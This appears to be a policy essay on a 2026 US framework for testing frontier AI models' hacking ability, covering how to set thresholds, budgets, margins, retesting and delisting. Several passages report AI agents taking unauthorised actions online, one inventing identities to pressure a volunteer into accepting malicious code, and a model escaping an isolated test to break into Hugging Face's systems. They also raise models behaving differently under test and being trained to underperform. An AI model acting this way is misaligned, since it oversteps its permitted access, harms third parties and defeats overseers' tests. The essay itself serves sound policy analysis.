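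Accounts of the government's role differ. OpenAI announced that it had told the government which partners were taking part. But according to McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, Altman reportedly told staff that officials were "approving access customer by customer", which would mean that they could also reject partners.

The preview resembled the partner selection described in the order, but it happened more than a month before the framework was ready. Nobody has published a finding that GPT-5.6 met a capability threshold, or evidence that a threshold existed by then. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the preview, argued that the order was in effect creating an involuntary approval system. The order gives officials no power to block a release. But the request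 to OpenAI came two weeks after the export order against Anthropic, so OpenAI had good reason to agree.

### Should the threshold be secret?

There is a good case for keeping the test questions secret. A developer could train a model on published questions, and detailed hacking tasks might help attackers. These reasons don't justify hiding which kinds of ability lead to a designation or how strong the evidence must be.

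A secret threshold also affects companies that stay out of the programme. "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," says Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group (Breaking Defense, 2026). According to the same article, the government may not even tell a developer about its assessment. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the order sets no deadline for a decision and gives developers little ability to challenge one. The firm also considers a covered model a strong candidate for export controls, so the label could lead to a binding restriction.

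Secrecy favours companies that already talk to the government. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely absent from the previews of the framework, and that groups on the left and right want the text published. By early September federal agencies also faced a lawsuit over the framework, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026).

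Public evidence may also be getting scarcer. The *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) asks about reports that the administration told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, to stop publishing its results. Without published results, outsiders can't compare a secret verdict with a public one.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes pairing secret tests with a public screen. Export controls have long worked this way. The government published the encryption key length or processor speed that brought a product under the rules, and kept its assessment methods classified. For AI, developers would use a published measure of compute or capability to see whether their model needed a review, and the classified test would then determine the outcome.

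De Mooy accepts that compute alone is a poor screen. A public hacking test would help, although a developer could train a model to do badly on it. Officials could allow for that by setting a low public threshold. This would bring in more harmless models, but each would face only a time-limited review, not an automatic restriction.

The NSA's director both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it, another problem that publishing the screen would not solve. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. The government would still make the final decision.

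### How to build a capability threshold

"Good at hacking" is too vague for a legal threshold. An agency has to make at least five choices before it can measure such a capability. The examples here are invented.

| Part of the threshold | Example |
|---|---|
| The harmful task | Breaking into a company's network without human help |
| The test set | 100 simulated networks that nobody has published |
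| The pass mark | Breaking into 50 of them |
| The budget | Standard hacking tools, ten attempts and $1,000 per network |
| The margin for error | Restricting any model that scores 40 or more |

The number of attempts allowed can change the result as much as the model does. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of breaking into each network on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent. With one attempt per network, it will break into about 10 of the 100. With ten attempts, its chance on each network rises to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, so it will break into about 65. The extra attempts move the same model from well below the pass mark to well above it.

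The margin allows for luck. The typical random error in a success rate is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the true success rate and n is the number of tasks. For a model that succeeds half the time on 100 networks, this is 5 percentage points. About 95% of its results will fall within two standard errors, between 40 and 60. If the agency restricted only models that scored at least 50, this model would escape nearly half the time. Acting at 40 would catch it in about 98% of tests, but would also catch some weaker models. With 400 networks, the agency could halve the margin.

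This formula accounts only for chance, not for a clever user who gets more out of the model than the testers did. Testers have to estimate that part of the margin from how much scores have risen when people improved the tools around earlier models.

Companies' own thresholds describe harm in words and leave more to judgement. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 puts a model in its "High" category for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. A model can do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. In February 2026 OpenAI allowed an unquantified margin for error by treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could automate a full attack.

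### What recent tests have measured

The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, built a simulated company network that takes an attacker 32 steps to cross. Its *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) gave each model 10 million tokens. GPT-4o, from 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 9.8.

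In April the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on the same network with 100 million tokens. The model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. It also solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking challenges. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The result therefore shows that Mythos Preview could take over a small, weakly defended network, but not how it would do against a well-defended one.

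Anthropic's own comparison from that month found a wider gap. Its researchers asked two models to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. An agency can separate models that far apart with a threshold almost anywhere between them. Classification gets harder once other developers release models that score in between.

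These numbers measure what a model can do when a tester asks, and they are a poor guide to what it will do unasked. In August 2026 the same British institute disclosed that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. In the worst case, according to Nextgov, an agent invented online identities to press a volunteer to accept malicious code, but the volunteer refused. A model could score below a hacking threshold and still behave this way, so an agency concerned about such behaviour needs a separate test for it.

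### Why a score doesn't last

The British institute found that increasing a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The increase required no particular skill from the person running the model. A 59% gain would take a model from 9.8 steps to about 15.6. If the legal threshold were 12 steps, that model would be unrestricted on the smaller budget and restricted on the larger one.

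Prices also fall. If the cost of running the model in the invented example halved, $1,000 would buy 20 attempts per network, assuming that money was what limited the number of attempts. The model's expected score would rise from 65 to 88 with no change to its weights. An agency that fixes its test budget in dollars therefore has to repeat its tests as prices fall. Fixing the budget in tokens keeps scores comparable over time, but the test gradually stops representing what an ordinary criminal can afford.

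**Fine-tuning can also raise a model's capability**, which matters most for open weights. OpenAI tried to measure this before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, by fine-tuning the larger version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For hacking, it trained the model on "capture the flag" challenges, which are practice problems with a hidden piece of text to find. The fine-tuned model still scored below o3, OpenAI's hosted model at the time, which OpenAI had rated below High in both fields.

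This was the right kind of test for an open-weight model because it measured what a hostile user could turn the weights into, not just what the developer had released. It was still only an estimate, since another team might have had better training data or more money. The comparison is now dated, because six months later OpenAI was treating one of its hosted models as High for cybersecurity, and open-weight models have also improved. The federal programme has not adopted the method, so the developer will largely decide whether anyone repeats it for the next open-weight release.

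**Tests also can't show which model is the most dangerous once several score 100%.** Researchers published Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions, in August 2024. The best model they tested solved 17.5% of the challenges without hints. By April 2026, Mythos Preview was solving every challenge in the subset Anthropic used, on every attempt.

A threshold on an old test also covers more models over time. A threshold of 50% on Cybench would have restricted no model in the original study, but by 2026 it would have covered models on general sale. Defense One reported in August that since April, Anthropic, OpenAI and others had released a "growing family" of models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's.

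A model may also perform differently when someone is testing it.

Cairncross argues that change is too fast for regulation, which he said would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it had gone through the process. This is a good objection to writing a test into a statute, but a weaker one to a law that names the harmful task and lets an agency replace the test, since hacking into a hospital will still be harmful when today's benchmark is useless. The executive order already takes this approach and directs agencies to "develop and maintain" the test.

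### One skill for attack and repair

A security engineer has to find a flaw before repairing it, and often writes a working exploit to prove that the flaw is serious. An attacker does the same work up to that point. A model that is more useful to one is usually more useful to the other, so no cutoff score on a capability test can separate models that help engineers from models that help attackers.

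The executive order treats the same ability as both a danger and a public benefit. It calls for a review of models that are very good at hacking, but it also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to them where appropriate. According to Defense One's summary of reporting in The New York Times, the NSA has been testing Anthropic's Mythos both on the defences of American military networks and on its ability to find weaknesses in Chinese and Russian ones.

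A capability test can put a model in a tier, but a second rule is needed to determine who may use it. The order calls these users trusted partners and gives no criteria for choosing them. De Mooy counted roughly 100 approved organisations in August and warned that researchers and small firms would never have the standing to negotiate access. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish access criteria based on what an organisation does.

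Published criteria would help a small water company find out whether it qualifies for access, but they wouldn't by themselves make that access useful. Jam Kraprayoon, one of the researchers in Rosen and O'Brien's collection, points out that hospitals often have tight budgets and small security teams, so giving them a powerful model won't make them safer unless somebody also adapts the tools to their work. A rule that restricts a model to trusted defenders may therefore exclude some who could use it well and admit others who can't.

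### Who would test thousands of variants?

The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI had run just over 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told ABC 17 News that CAISI doesn't have the staff or computing power that the big companies have for rigorous testing.

Even with more money, CAISI could not test every variant. In the invented example, one full test would cost up to $100,000, at $1,000 for each of 100 simulated networks. Testing the roughly 71,000 Qwen variants that appear in a year would cost about $7 billion. A cheap automatic screen could pick out the suspicious ones, but if it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless variants, about 700 of them a year would still go to the full test.

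Testing each base model once, in its most dangerous form, would be more practical. The testers would turn off the safeguards, add good tools and fine-tune the model for hacking, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If the result stayed well below the threshold, the agency could clear all variants made with no more than the testers' fine-tuning budget. A test of descent could link an unlabelled variant to its base model. The agency would then need to examine only variants with much more training, or with training data the testers had not anticipated.

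If the base model failed this test, the agency would have a harder choice. It could restrict every variant by default and require anyone who wanted one unrestricted to show that it was harmless. That requirement is reasonable for a company selling a security product but severe for a student who has fine-tuned a model to write poetry. Exempting small variants that fail a short hacking test would remove most cases like the student's with little effort.

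Theo Bearman, another researcher in Rosen and O'Brien's collection, wants qualified outside testers to share the work because government evaluators may not be able to keep up. He also warns that outside testers have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the short time companies gave them. Thirty days is enough to run a fixed set of challenges but leaves little time to fine-tune a model, build better tools for it and test it again.

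Testing can itself be dangerous. CAISI sometimes receives versions of models with weaker safeguards, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. OpenAI had loosened its model's safeguards for the same reason before the model escaped an isolated test and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. Spreading tests across many organisations would add capacity, but each would need a secure place to run a model that is trying to break into computers.

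### When to test again

A model needs another test after any change that could raise its score. Such changes include further training and new tools, such as software that divides an attack among many copies of a model. De Mooy argues that officials should eventually assess these whole systems, because the risk depends on which models call one another and what they can access. A company that hosts a model can report such changes, but nobody can report every change to an open-weight model, so an agency would have to repeat its own test when a better way to raise the model's score became public.

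Anthropic's 2024 safety policy called for a new full assessment in two cases. The first was when a model had become notably more capable, with a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better methods) as one measure. The second was after six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements in drawing out a model's abilities, which would catch gradual progress in tools that no single update makes obvious. An agency could use similar triggers, and retest sooner if an attack showed that a cleared model was more capable than its score indicated.

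### How a model leaves a tier

The executive order has no procedure for removing the "covered" label. It limits the government's early access to 30 days but has no rule for what happens if officials still have concerns after that. De Mooy wants release to go ahead at that point unless the government names a legal power to continue the restriction and explains why it applies. Developers would also get a written explanation with only the necessary secrets removed, a defined way to get the restriction lifted, and an appeal to a different authority.

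A developer might appeal on the ground that a model's score was wrong. Retesting the model on new tasks could settle the appeal, but the agency should not remove the model from the tier the first time it scores just below the cutoff. A model whose true success rate is 40% would score below a 40% cutoff nearly half the time by chance. Requiring two low scores on new tasks, or setting a lower cutoff for leaving the tier than for entering it, would make models less likely to move in and out because of random error.

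Age is a more common reason to remove a model from the list. In time, any restricted model will be weaker than models that anyone can download, and restricting it will then inconvenience defenders without stopping attackers. The agency could remove it once an unrestricted model did the same harmful task at a similar cost. The agency would have to test for that task rather than rely on a general benchmark. Other restricted models should not count, because attackers can't freely use them.

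Under this rule, one open-weight release could end the restrictions on every model of equal ability. Keeping the hosted models restricted would still make some attacks less convenient, but that benefit would shrink as people copied the open model.

Some definitions would remove old models automatically. The Center for American Progress describes frontier models as those that match or exceed today's most advanced models, and notes that this benchmark moves. Under this definition, a model leaves the category when better ones overtake it, even if it can still break into a hospital's computers. A fixed threshold would keep the model in the category until someone removed it. An agency could combine a fixed threshold with an expiry date, with each designation lapsing after a year unless a new test showed that the model still gave attackers something they couldn't easily get elsewhere.
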